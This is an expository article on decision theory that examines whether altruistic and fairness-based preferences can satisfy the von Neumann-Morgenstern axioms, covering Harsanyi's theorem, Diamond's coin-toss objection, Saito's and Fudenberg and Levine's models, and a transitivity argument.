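# Altruistic preferences and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms: transitivity, independence and coherence arguments

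## The four axioms, and how an altruist can satisfy them

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem says that if a person's preferences between gambles obey four conditions, or axioms, then the person ranks gambles by expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced the theory in 1944, and for decades economists and statisticians used it as their leading model of rational choice under risk.

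In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson describe this kind of decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. It therefore seems to allow for people who care about others. Yet altruists sometimes choose in ways that seem to break the axioms, especially when they care about fair treatment as well as who gets what. The dispute centres on two of the four axioms, transitivity and independence. Some writers conclude that the axioms are too narrow, some that the altruists are making a mistake, and some that a fuller description of what altruists want removes the conflict.

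### Lotteries over allocations

Suppose Ann has to make a choice that affects Ben. An allocation specifies what each person gets, so (8, 6) means $8 for Ann and $6 for Ben. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and here the outcomes are allocations. In the lottery ½(8, 6) + ½(0, 0), a fair coin toss decides whether Ann gets $8 and Ben gets $6 or both get nothing. An allocation that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, with probability 1.

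X ≽ Y means that Ann finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y that she strictly prefers X, and X ∼ Y that she is indifferent. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In this theory, a mixture is defined only by its final probabilities, so two coin tosses that give each of four allocations a one-in-four chance are the same lottery as one spin of a wheel with four equal parts.

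Ann's preference is altruistic, or other-regarding, if it depends on what Ben gets or how he is treated, and not only on her own gain.

### The axioms

Completeness requires that Ann can compare any two lotteries: X ≽ Y, or Y ≽ X, or both. Given (8, 6) and (10, 0), for example, she must prefer one or be indifferent between them. According to *Decision Theory*, the strength of this condition depends on what a preference is. If preferences are choices, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose. If they are judgements about which option is better, completeness is more doubtful, since a parent may have no judgement about which of two children has the stronger claim.

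Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If Ann finds (8, 6) at least as good as (10, 0), and (10, 0) at least as good as (5, 5), she must find (8, 6) at least as good as (5, 5). In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) combines completeness and transitivity in a single ordering axiom and observes that people usually regard violations of transitivity as mistakes that any reasonable person would gladly correct.

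Independence requires that if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every probability p above 0 and up to 1. If Ann prefers (8, 6) to (10, 0), she must also prefer a coin toss between (8, 6) and (0, 0) to a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 0). The usual defence, as Fishburn gives it, treats each mixture as a two-stage lottery. If heads brings (0, 0) whichever toss Ann chooses, it gives her no reason to favour either one. Tails brings (8, 6) under one and (10, 0) under the other, and she prefers (8, 6). Her ranking of the two tosses should therefore follow her ranking of the two allocations.

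Continuity rules out infinite gaps in value. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that aX + (1 − a)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ bX + (1 − b)Z. If Ann ranks (8, 6) above (10, 0) and (10, 0) above (0, 0), then she prefers a gamble between (8, 6) and (0, 0) to a sure (10, 0), provided the chance of (0, 0) is small enough. Fishburn regards this axiom mainly as "a concession to our system of real numbers", though he grants it a degree of common sense.

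An altruist can violate continuity while satisfying the other three axioms. Suppose that Ann gives saving Ben's life absolute priority over any sum of money. She prefers "Ben lives and Ann gets $1,000" to "Ben lives and Ann gets nothing", and prefers that to "Ben dies and Ann gets $1,000". Continuity requires her to accept some small enough risk to Ben's life for the $1,000, but she refuses any risk above zero. She ranks lotteries by Ben's chance of survival and uses her expected money only to break ties. Representing this ranking requires two numbers for each lottery instead of one. Few people live by such a rule. Anyone who drives a friend across town to a cheaper shop, for example, accepts a small risk to the friend's life to save a little money.

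### The theorem, and where the utilities come from

The VNM theorem holds that a person's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u under X is at least as great as under Y.

The function is unique up to a choice of scale. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the ranking of lotteries.

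It is easy to show that if Ann ranks lotteries by expected utility, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. They are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive. The expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Z is p times that of X plus (1 − p) times that of Z. When Ann compares this lottery with pY + (1 − p)Z, the Z terms cancel, which gives independence. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture changes continuously with p.

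The other direction derives the utilities from the axioms. Let (10, 10) be the best allocation and (0, 0) the worst, with utilities 1 and 0. For each allocation in between, let p be the probability at which Ann is indifferent between having that allocation for certain and a lottery that gives (10, 10) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. The axioms together ensure that p exists and is unique, since Ann always prefers a higher chance of the better prize. The allocation's utility is p.

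Suppose Ann answers 11/15 for (8, 6) and 10/15 for (10, 0), and is offered a coin toss between the two. By independence, she can swap each allocation for the gamble she finds equally good, and the toss stays equally good. She then holds a 10.5/15, or 70 per cent, chance of (10, 10). The utility of the toss is 0.7, the average of the two utilities, as the formula requires. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best allocation, and Ann ranks lotteries by that chance. Where there is no best or worst outcome, Fishburn's proof builds the scale between two lotteries and then extends it outwards.

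This construction matters for altruism because it defines what "utility" means. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli started from a person's subjective value for wealth and proposed that people maximise its expectation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and derived expected utility from them. Their utilities therefore represent what a person would choose. Fishburn notes that the word "utility", which economists had long used for psychic satisfaction, caused a decade of confusion. A woman who gives away her last dollar and is miserable about it can still have a VNM utility function that ranks giving above keeping.

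### An altruist who obeys all four

The axioms constrain the pattern of Ann's preferences over lotteries, whatever the outcomes are, and none of them refers to self-interest. Economists have often added self-interest by letting the outcomes be the chooser's own wealth. Kaplanski and Levy (2017) have this version in mind when they write in *Envy and Altruism* that the VNM approach assumes a self-interested individual. Their description fits much of economic practice, but it does not follow from the theorem.

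Take the utility function

u(self, other) = self + 0.5 × other.

Ann values a dollar for Ben at half a dollar for herself. She scores (8, 6), which gives her $8 and Ben $6, at 8 + 3 = 11, and she scores (10, 0) at 10, so she will give up $2 for Ben to get $6. If each allocation is mixed half and half with (0, 0), the expected scores are 5.5 and 5. If each is mixed with (0, 100) instead, they are 30.5 and 30. The order stays the same, as independence requires, and it would do so for any third lottery. Ann satisfies all four axioms because she ranks every lottery by its expected score.

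The weight of 0.5 is the rate at which Ann herself trades off Ben's welfare against her own. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) study additive functions like this one in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*. They point out that any model of altruism involves some comparison between people, but that the comparison can be made entirely within one individual's preferences. Ann therefore doesn't need an objective measure of how Ben's welfare compares with hers.

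The case is harder if Ben cares about Ann in return, and each cares about the other's overall well-being, altruism included. Ann's value then depends on Ben's, which depends on Ann's. In simple cases, this circularity can be resolved. Let a and b be what Ann and Ben get, and let their overall values be A = a + 0.5B and B = b + 0.5A. Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = (4/3)(a + 0.5b), which ranks allocations exactly as Ann's original function did. This method fails if each gives the other's value a full weight of 1, since the equations then have no solution unless a + b = 0. Simon and colleagues find that the interdependence can be resolved in most cases. Their theorems cover only outcomes without risk, though they expect the approach to extend to gambles.

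The function need not be a weighted sum either. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2011) review five well-known economic models of social preference. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller degree, having more. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model gives weight to the worse-off person's payoff and to the total payoff. All five models rank allocations that involve no risk, and any of them can serve as a VNM utility function. If lotteries are then ranked by the expected value of that function, independence holds. A great deal of concern for other people is therefore compatible with the axioms, including a dislike of unequal results.

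### When the record leaves other people out

The most common reason for thinking that altruists break the axioms is an incomplete record of their choices. Suppose that an observer writes down only Ann's own money. When she picks (8, 6) over (10, 0), the observer writes "8 over 10", and she seems to prefer less to more. The next day she picks (10, 0) over (8, 0), in line with her utility function, and the observer writes "10 over 8". The record now looks contradictory as well. Recording Ben's money too removes both problems. Simon and colleagues make the more general point that an altruist's choices can violate the axioms for utility over her own outcomes and still be compatible with rational choice once her utility function takes other people into account.

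The problem extends beyond cases where Ann sacrifices money to help Ben, as first-degree stochastic dominance shows. One lottery dominates another in Ann's own money if, for every sum, it gives her at least as good a chance of receiving that sum or more, and for some sum a better chance. As Fishburn explains, one lottery dominates another exactly when every utility function that rises with money ranks the first higher. An observer who sees Ann choose a dominated lottery will therefore conclude that no such function fits her choices.

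Kaplanski and Levy show that altruism can lead to dominated choices even when the chooser cannot affect the other person's wealth. For example, a coin toss determines how much money Ben has, and Ann cannot change this. She chooses between two investments whose payoffs depend on the same toss.

| | Heads: Ben has $0 | Tails: Ben has $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment A pays Ann | $36 | $0 |
| Investment B pays Ann | $0 | $44 |

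In Ann's own money, B dominates A, because an even chance of $44 beats an even chance of $36. But suppose Ann cares about the pair's total, with each extra dollar counting for less as the total grows, and her utility is the square root of self + other. Investment A then has an expected utility of ½√36 + ½√100 = 8, and investment B has ½√0 + ½√144 = 6. She chooses A because it pays when the pair has nothing else. She is maximising expected utility, and she breaks no axiom over allocations.

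The result depends on the mixed derivative of Ann's utility function, which measures how the value to her of an extra dollar of her own changes as Ben gets richer. Here it is negative. For an additive function such as self + 0.5 × other, it is zero. Ben's money then adds the same amount to Ann's utility under both investments, so she chooses based on her own money and takes B. With an additive function, Ann can still look irrational in a record that shows only her own money, but only when her choice changes what Ben gets.

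Describing outcomes more fully does not resolve every apparent violation of the axioms. Borah (2009) describes choices in which about 30 per cent of subjects gave another person some chance of getting 20 euros, with an average probability of about 0.09. Borah counts these choices as violations of stochastic dominance that expected utility cannot explain, even though the outcomes already include the other person's money.

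### Fairness before and after the draw

Cases of that sort depend on a distinction between two kinds of fairness. Ex ante fairness is equality of people's chances before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post fairness is equality of what they get afterwards. Saito (2012), in *Social Preferences under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difference with two drifters on an island and a plank that can carry only one of them to safety. A fifty-fifty draw for the plank is equal ex ante but as unequal as possible ex post, whoever wins.

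Lotteries over money can also distinguish ex ante fairness from ex post fairness. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) compare the lottery ½(0, 0) + ½(30, 30) with the lottery ½(0, 30) + ½(30, 0). Both are fair ex ante because each person has an even chance of $30, but the two people always end up equal only in the first.

Ann's additive function gives each of these lotteries 22.5, so she is indifferent. Fishburn reports that, in general, a utility function is a sum of separate parts, here one per person, exactly when the chooser is indifferent between all lotteries that give each person the same individual prospects. Someone who cares about ex post fairness therefore needs a non-additive function. One example is u = self + 0.5 × other − 0.25 × |self − other|, which subtracts a quarter of the gap between the two payoffs. The first lottery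 still scores 22.5, while the second drops to 15. Ann now prefers that she and Ben do well or badly together, and she still satisfies the axioms.

Ex ante fairness is harder to accommodate, because it is a property of the whole lottery and can't be represented by a function of what Ann and Ben finally receive. For Fudenberg and Levine, a person shows ex ante fairness towards someone else if she would make a sacrifice for him on one side of a coin toss, because the other side treats him badly, but would not make the same sacrifice when choosing between two certain allocations. A parent who would rather toss a coin for an indivisible treat than hand it to either child has a related concern. These preferences are the first to conflict seriously with independence.

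Writers also differ over what ex ante fairness equalises. Saito compares expected payoffs, whereas Feldman and López Vargas compare each person's whole range of chances. If Ann gets $10 for certain and Ben gets $20 or nothing on a coin toss, the lottery is equal by Saito's measure but not by Feldman and López Vargas's.

A preference for equal splits is weak evidence of either kind of fairness. Suppose Ann's utility is √self + √other. She prefers (8, 8), which scores about 5.7, to (16, 0), which scores 4, only because extra money does less good to someone who already has plenty. Fudenberg and Levine note that altruism and fairness are hard to tell apart when outcomes are certain, and that lotteries make the difference much clearer.

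### Describing choices and judging them

Whether people break the axioms is a descriptive question that experiments can answer. Feldman and López Vargas, for example, find that 50 to 60 per cent of their participants consistently seek ex ante fairness. Such findings cannot settle the normative question of whether people should obey the axioms, just as a survey of common errors in arithmetic would not be evidence against arithmetic. Fishburn cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1986 that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate.

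The two questions are still related. Normative theory, as Fishburn presents it, is based on the assumption that reasonable people who understand the axioms would want their preferences to satisfy them. If thoughtful altruists understand independence, see that their preferences violate it and still decline to change them, that assumption is in doubt. So it matters a lot whether a violation comes from the way an experimenter framed the question or from a considered refusal by an intelligent, well-informed person. Defenders of the axioms also argue that people who violate them will accept trades that lose them money, and this argument does not depend on anyone agreeing with the axioms.

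## The case that fairness justifies breaking independence

The dispute over fairness and independence grew out of a theorem about society as a whole. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how an impartial observer should rank lotteries that affect many people. The observer can be a person who sets her own interests aside, as a parent does when dividing things among her children.

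### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the VNM axioms, and that the observer's ranking obeys them too. He also assumed the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is indifferent as well, and if someone prefers X while nobody prefers Y, the observer prefers X. It follows that she ranks outcomes by a weighted sum

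W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one person's VNM utility and each w is a positive weight. The theorem leaves the weights open, though an impartial observer would presumably make them equal once she had put the utilities on a common scale. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Harsanyi and many other scholars celebrated the theorem as a vindication of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

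Independence makes the formula a sum. The Pareto principle requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries if each person's expected utility is the same under both, so her valuation of a lottery can depend only on people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries give her. Under independence, the observer's valuation of the coin toss must also be the average of her valuations of the two lotteries. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, meets this condition for every pair of lotteries. Without independence, she could apply a curved function to people's expected utilities, and such a function can rank an even spread of chances above an uneven one.

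Harsanyi's observer can still favour an equal distribution of money, if an extra dollar adds less to the utility of someone who already has plenty. But as Fleurbaey and Zuber point out, her dislike of unequal consumption is exactly as strong as people's own dislike of risk, and she is indifferent to inequality in expected utilities.

An observer who wants to do more for the worse-off has to give up one of the premises. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) describes her choice as one between irrationality and paternalism, "two great evils in mainstream welfare economics". Suppose she scores allocations by the total minus half the gap between the two payoffs, and ranks lotteries by their expected score. A sure (4, 4) scores 8, while a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 5, so she imposes (4, 4). If the two people care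 only about their expected money, both prefer the toss, which is worth $5 to each. She overrides their wishes but never violates independence, so a dislike of unequal results gives her no reason to reject the axiom.

### Diamond's objection and the mother's coin

A concern for equal chances gives an altruist a reason to break independence. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) compared two policies for a society of two people. One policy always gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0. The other uses a coin toss to decide who gets the 1. Harsanyi's sum is the same under both. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives the second person a fair chance. He was willing to accept independence for a person's own affairs, where it seems reasonable to care only about outcomes, but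 thought society also has an interest in how it makes its choices.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, moved the example into a family. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, here Abby and Sam. She is indifferent between giving it to Abby and giving it to Sam, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to doing either. Let A be "Abby gets the treat" and S be "Sam gets the treat". The contradiction with independence takes two lines:

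1. A ∼ S, so by independence ½A + ½S ∼ ½S + ½S.
2. ½S + ½S is simply S, so the coin toss is no better than giving Sam the treat.

The axiom covers strict preference, but together with the other three it extends to indifference. Even if the mother slightly favoured one child, the axiom would not let her prefer the toss. If A ≻ S, mixing each half and half with A gives A ≻ ½A + ½S, so she should give the treat to Abby. The toss's utility is the average of the utilities of A and S, so it cannot be higher than both.

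A mother who is indifferent about which child gets a treat violates independence only if she strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. She might instead toss a coin just because it is a quick way to decide. Suppose she can either give one child a whole treat or toss a coin for a treat with a bite missing. If the coin is only a tie-breaker, she will give away the whole treat. If she cares about the children's chances, she may still prefer to toss. Fudenberg and Levine observe that people who value fairness and have continuous preferences will make some small sacrifice for it. They also cite draft lotteries, which decide at random who must serve in the army, as evidence that ex ante fairness is a common concern. That evidence is weaker than the mother's case, because a draft lottery also prevents bribery and favouritism, which gives even someone who cares only about results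 a reason to want one.

### How little fairness it takes

The mother has no stake in the treat, but Fudenberg and Levine show that the same conflict arises for someone who does. Suppose Ann finds (8, 5) at least as good as (7, 7), so she won't give up $1 for Ben to get $2 more. Now suppose the outcome depends on a coin toss. On heads, Ann gets $1,000 and Ben gets nothing. On tails, they get either (8, 5) or (7, 7), and Ann must decide in advance which. This time she strictly prefers (7, 7), because Ben already does worse on heads. But heads gives (1000, 0) whatever she decides, so independence requires her to rank (8, 5) and (7, 7) as she did without the toss.

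Fudenberg and Levine call this pattern "ex ante fairness for you". Writing m for the chooser's money and y for the other person's, they require only that there is some case in which

(m₂, y₁) ≽ (m₁, y₂), but ½(M, Y) + ½(m₁, y₂) ≻ ½(M, Y) + ½(m₂, y₁).

Here m₂ is more than m₁ and y₂ is more than y₁, so choosing (m₁, y₂) is a sacrifice. If the coin lands the other way, the outcome is (M, Y), which gives the chooser more than m₂ and the other person less than y₁. Their Theorem 1 is that no preferences satisfy both this condition and independence.

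Theorem 2 shows that independence is also incompatible with "ex ante fairness for me", in which the chooser protects her own chances. Suppose Ann finds (7, 7) at least as good as (8, 5) when both are certain. If heads would bring (0, 1000), however, she chooses (8, 5) for tails because heads already favours Ben.

The proofs are immediate, since each condition describes a failure of independence. The theorems matter because the conditions are so weak. A single case of the pattern is enough, and it need only involve a fair coin. Fudenberg and Levine do not assume that fairness means equal division, so someone might think it fair for the other person to get four times as much as she does. Because the proofs use independence only for fair coins, the theorems also cover some theories that reject expected utility. Prospect theory, for example, describes people as giving distorted weights to probabilities.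 Versions that leave a probability of one half undistorted satisfy independence for coin tosses, so they can't represent ex ante fairness either.

The theorems show that Ann cannot give even a little weight to ex ante fairness and still fully satisfy independence, but none of this shows that her preferences are reasonable.

### Why the standard models miss it

Fudenberg and Levine apply the theorems to the five models of social preference that they review.

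| Model | What Ann's utility depends on |
|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Her own money, less a penalty for having less than Ben or a smaller one for having more |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | Her own money, and how close her share of the total is to half |
| Charness and Rabin | A weighted average of her own money, the lower of the two payoffs and the total |
| Cox and Sadiraj | Both payoffs, each with diminishing returns, with at least as much weight on Ben's when Ann is ahead as when she is behind |
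| Andreoni and Miller | Both payoffs, each raised to the same power, with a fixed weight on Ben's |

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's formula is

U(m, y) = m − α × max(y − m, 0) − β × max(m − y, 0).

α measures how much Ann dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. At most one penalty applies to any allocation. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.3. Then (7, 5) scores 6.4 and (6, 10) scores 3.6, so Ann prefers (7, 5). Now suppose heads brings (40, 0), which scores 28, and she chooses between the same two allocations for tails. Her expected utility is 17.2 with (7, 5) and 15.8 with (6, 10). Heads adds 14 to both figures, so it can't affect her choice. The heads term also cancels in the other four models, and with any other function of what Ann and Ben finally receive.

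An alternative is to apply the formula to expected money. With (7, 5) on tails, Ann expects $23.50 and Ben $2.50, which scores 17.2. With (6, 10), they expect $23 and $5, which scores 17.6, so Ann now makes the sacrifice. When both allocations were certain, she rejected (6, 10) mainly because it put her behind Ben. Here the chance of heads keeps her far ahead on average, so that objection no longer applies. This version of the model displays ex ante fairness and violates independence.

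### Models that give up independence

A more general approach is to apply a concave function to each person's expected utility and add the results. A concave function rises more and more slowly, so raising a low expected utility adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. Simon Grant and colleagues arrived at a formula of this type in 2010, in a study of Harsanyi's impartial observer. For example, the mother could add the square roots of the children's chances of getting the treat. Giving Abby the treat then scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the coin toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41.

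The approach also reproduces Ann's choices in the $1,000 example. Suppose she scores a lottery by the square root of her own expected money plus 0.4 times the square root of Ben's. When the allocations are certain, (8, 5) scores 3.72 and (7, 7) scores 3.70, so she prefers (8, 5). With (1000, 0) on heads, choosing (8, 5) for tails scores 23.08 and choosing (7, 7) scores 23.19, so she prefers (7, 7). Ann expects so much money in this lottery that another 50 cents adds little to her score, while Ben expects so little that another dollar for him adds more.

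Functions of this kind depend only on each person's separate prospects. They score a coin toss that gives both children a treat or neither the same as one that gives a treat to exactly one of them. As Fudenberg and Levine point out, someone with such preferences cannot care about ex post fairness.

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two concerns. He describes two brothers who like to share everything. One of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. If he goes secretly, he will feel guilty. If he tells his brother and they toss a coin, their chances are equal, but he will feel envy if he loses. Saito scores a lottery by

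V = δ × U(expected allocation) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of U),

where U is Fehr and Schmidt's function and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ex ante equality.

In a simplified version, an outside allocator has no money at stake and uses the earlier function, U = total − 0.5 × gap. She gives ex ante equality a weight of 0.4.

| Option | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
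| (10, 0) for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the expected allocation is (5, 5), which has a total of 10 and no gap, so it scores 10. Each actual result has a total of 10 and a gap of 10, so it scores 5. The combined score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Independence would require a score of 5, because the toss is a mixture of two allocations that each score 5. The last row shows her concern for ex post fairness, since she prefers the toss in which the two people win or lose together.

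Saito keeps independence for mixtures with an equal allocation, such as (3, 3), because adding the same amount to everyone's prospects cannot change who is ahead on average. He also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another both ex ante and ex post, the person finds it at least as good overall. Together with some standard conditions on how she ranks riskless allocations, these assumptions hold exactly when his formula describes her preferences. She then breaks independence if and only if she dislikes inequality and δ is above zero.

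The formula also shows when someone with a stake in the prize will toss a coin for it. If the prize is worth 1, keeping it scores 1 − β, while tossing scores ½ ex ante and ½ − ½(α + β) ex post. Assuming that α is greater than β, Saito shows that this person tosses when δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β). Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 per cent of people have α = 1 and β = 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.875. Someone with β below 0.5 keeps the prize whatever her δ. So in this model someone with a stake needs a very strong concern for equal chances before she will toss, whereas any δ above zero is enough for the outside allocator.

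However, Saito's model can't reproduce Fudenberg and Levine's $1,000 example. Ann is never behind Ben in (8, 5), (7, 7) or (1000, 0). As long as she is not behind, Fehr and Schmidt's function is linear, and the ex ante and ex post scores are equal. Her preferences over these lotteries therefore satisfy independence. Saito shows that the model can use Charness and Rabin's function instead, but this doesn't help, because that function is linear over the same range. His model covers cases where the coin could put either person ahead, as with the brothers' ticket, but not cases where Ann only wants to make up for Ben's poor prospects.

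Another question is whose chances the ex ante part should compare. Saito criticises Borah's model, in which the adjustment for opportunity depends only on the other person's chances. Ben has an even chance of getting 1 both in the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and in the toss between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so Borah's adjustment is the same for both. But in the second toss Ann is certain to get 1, and Saito argues that it would be natural to call Ben's opportunity unequal.

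With several recipients, a single weight on ex ante fairness may also be too restrictive. Ann might want a colleague to have the same chances she has, but care about what her brother actually ends up with. Seiji Takanashi's *Heterogeneity of ex post fairness and ex ante fairness* (2025) allows this weight to differ between recipients. In *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2026), Hashidate and Yoshihara note that Saito's model cannot represent such a pattern, and that it is equivalent to Takanashi's when there is only one recipient. In an earlier working paper, *Ex post fairness and ex ante fairness in social preferences under risk*, Takanashi aimed to keep as much of expected utility theory as the two kinds of fairness allow.

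These models show that someone can break independence systematically while having complete and transitive preferences, but they don't show whether she should.

### What remains after the toss

Defenders of Harsanyi reply that a coin toss has no value once the mother has handed out the treat. If Abby wins, the result is the same as if the mother had given her the treat directly. If Sam wins, the positions are reversed, and the mother is indifferent between the two results. She therefore prefers the toss even though neither outcome is better, by her own ranking, than giving Abby the treat. Timing seems to affect ordinary people's judgements of fairness too. In an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, subjects most commonly chose the ex ante fair option beforehand and switched to the ex post fair one afterwards.

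In 1975 Harsanyi replied to Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen that when we act on behalf of others we must follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. Sen answered in 1976 that he did not believe a higher standard of rationality required independence. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts the exchange, suggests that acting for society calls for more caution about risk than people show in their own lives, and that Harsanyi's axioms forbid this extra caution. Harsanyi's remark does not settle much, because Diamond and Sen dispute whether independence is part of rationality.

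The argument from dominance is a stronger challenge to them. Dominance is the principle that if one option is better than another however the uncertainty turns out, it is better overall. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard it as the minimal requirement of social rationality, and the allocator with a weight of 0.4 violates it. Suppose she can either give one person $10 or toss a coin to decide which of two people gets $8. The toss has an ex ante score of 8 and an ex post score of 4, so its combined score is 5.6. She prefers it to (10, 0), which scores 5. But the toss will result in either (8, 0) or (0, 8), each of which scores 4, so she prefers an option that is certain to produce a result she ranks below (10, 0). The mother who tosses a coin for a treat with a bite missing violates dominance in the same way.

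Fleurbaey and colleagues add that criteria which mix ex ante and ex post evaluation typically violate the Pareto principle too. The allocator scores a sure (4, 4) at 8 and the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 7, so she imposes (4, 4) even if both people prefer the toss. The purely ex ante approach avoids this problem by scoring the toss at 10, but it still violates dominance and can lead people to abandon their own plans partway through. Fleurbaey and colleagues think that the problem with plans can be fixed, but that the violation of dominance is more serious.

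The defenders can also argue that, although neither child knows who will win, the mother knows that one of them will go without. Fleurbaey and colleagues report a similar argument from Fleurbaey's earlier work. An observer who knows the final distribution, but not who the winners will be, faces no risk and may give priority to the interests of the people who are bound to lose. On that view, an equal chance reflects the children's ignorance and does nothing for whichever child ends up without a treat.

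Diamond's side must also explain why chances count at the time of the mother's decision and not before. Suppose she always gives single treats to the child whose birthday comes earlier in the year. Abby and Sam had equal chances of the earlier birthday before they were born, but few people would think this rule as fair as tossing a coin today. One answer is that the mother owes both children equal consideration when she decides, and a rule that always favours Abby does not give Sam that.

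This answer also suggests a reply to the argument from dominance. Sam can complain that his mother passed him over if she just gives Abby the treat, but not if he loses a fair toss. The two results are the same only if we describe them solely by who has the treat. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that what could have happened may matter in judging whether someone was treated fairly, and they let the evaluation of a result depend on it. The mother might then rank "Abby gets a slightly smaller treat after a fair toss" above "Abby gets a whole treat because I chose her", in which case the toss no longer violates dominance.

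The dispute therefore depends on whether having had a chance at the treat still matters after losing the draw. If it doesn't, the mother's willingness to give up a bite of the treat to provide that chance is hard to justify. If it does, she has a good reason to toss a coin, but a defender of expected utility can include that reason in the description of the outcome, which may remove the violation of independence. To show that fairness justifies breaking the axiom, Diamond's side has to maintain that equality of chances is a property of the whole lottery and can't be part of any single outcome.

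## The case that concern for others breaks transitivity

Saito's allocator and the mother who adds square roots both break independence, but each ranks lotteries by a single score, so their preferences are transitive. There are also arguments that concern for others can produce a cycle, in which Ann prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A cycle is worse for her than a failure of independence, because whichever option she picks, she prefers another.

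Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Suppose Ann is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, but prefers Z to X. Then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but not X ≽ Z. She can still settle on Z, since she prefers neither of the others to it.

### Sharing the same fate

In the March 2011 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Levine follow their two theorems on independence with a third, on transitivity. It starts from ex post fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben each get $1 or nothing, and Ann prefers that they win or lose together. Fudenberg and Levine then add two conditions:

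- **Independent individual risk preference:** Ann's ranking of gambles over her own money doesn't depend on what Ben gets.
- **State independence:** it makes no difference to Ann if the outcomes for heads and tails change places.

The theorem is that no transitive preferences combine these two conditions with ex post fairness. Four gambles are enough to show why.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
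| Together | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Apart | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Apart, swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Together, swapped | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

1. Ann prefers Together to Apart. Ben gets his dollar on tails in both, so she is choosing to have her own dollar on tails as well.
2. By state independence, she is indifferent between Apart and Apart, swapped.
3. In both swapped gambles, Ben gets his dollar on heads. Ann's ranking of her own gambles can't depend on this, so she must still want her dollar on tails. She therefore prefers Apart, swapped to Together, swapped.
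4. By state independence, she is indifferent between Together, swapped and Together, which is where she started.

Step 3 is the weak point. Ann wanted her dollar on tails only because Ben's was there, so once his moves to heads, she has the same reason to want hers on heads. Someone who cares about sharing Ben's fate should reject independent individual risk preference, which removes the cycle. The earlier utility function self + 0.5 × other − 0.25 × |self − other| gives both Together gambles 0.75 and both Apart gambles 0.5. It satisfies state independence, ex post fairness and all four VNM axioms.

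Ann could instead give up ex post fairness, as in Grant and colleagues' formula, which depends only on each person's separate prospects. Giving up state independence would mean caring whether good luck comes on heads or on tails. She can't do that in the VNM framework, because a lottery is only a list of outcomes and probabilities, so Together and its swapped version are the same lottery. The argument then has only two steps, that Ann prefers Together to Apart and that she prefers Apart to Together. Dropping transitivity would not remove this contradiction.

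In an August 2011 revision, Fudenberg and Levine reach the same result from a weaker condition, which they call correlation invariance. It requires only that Ann's ranking of her own gambles stay the same when Ben's two payoffs are swapped. The condition allows her to care how much Ben has. She might accept an even chance of an extra $2 when Ben is sure of $1, and refuse it when he is sure of nothing. But it rules out her caring whether his luck coincides with hers, which is the central concern of ex post fairness.

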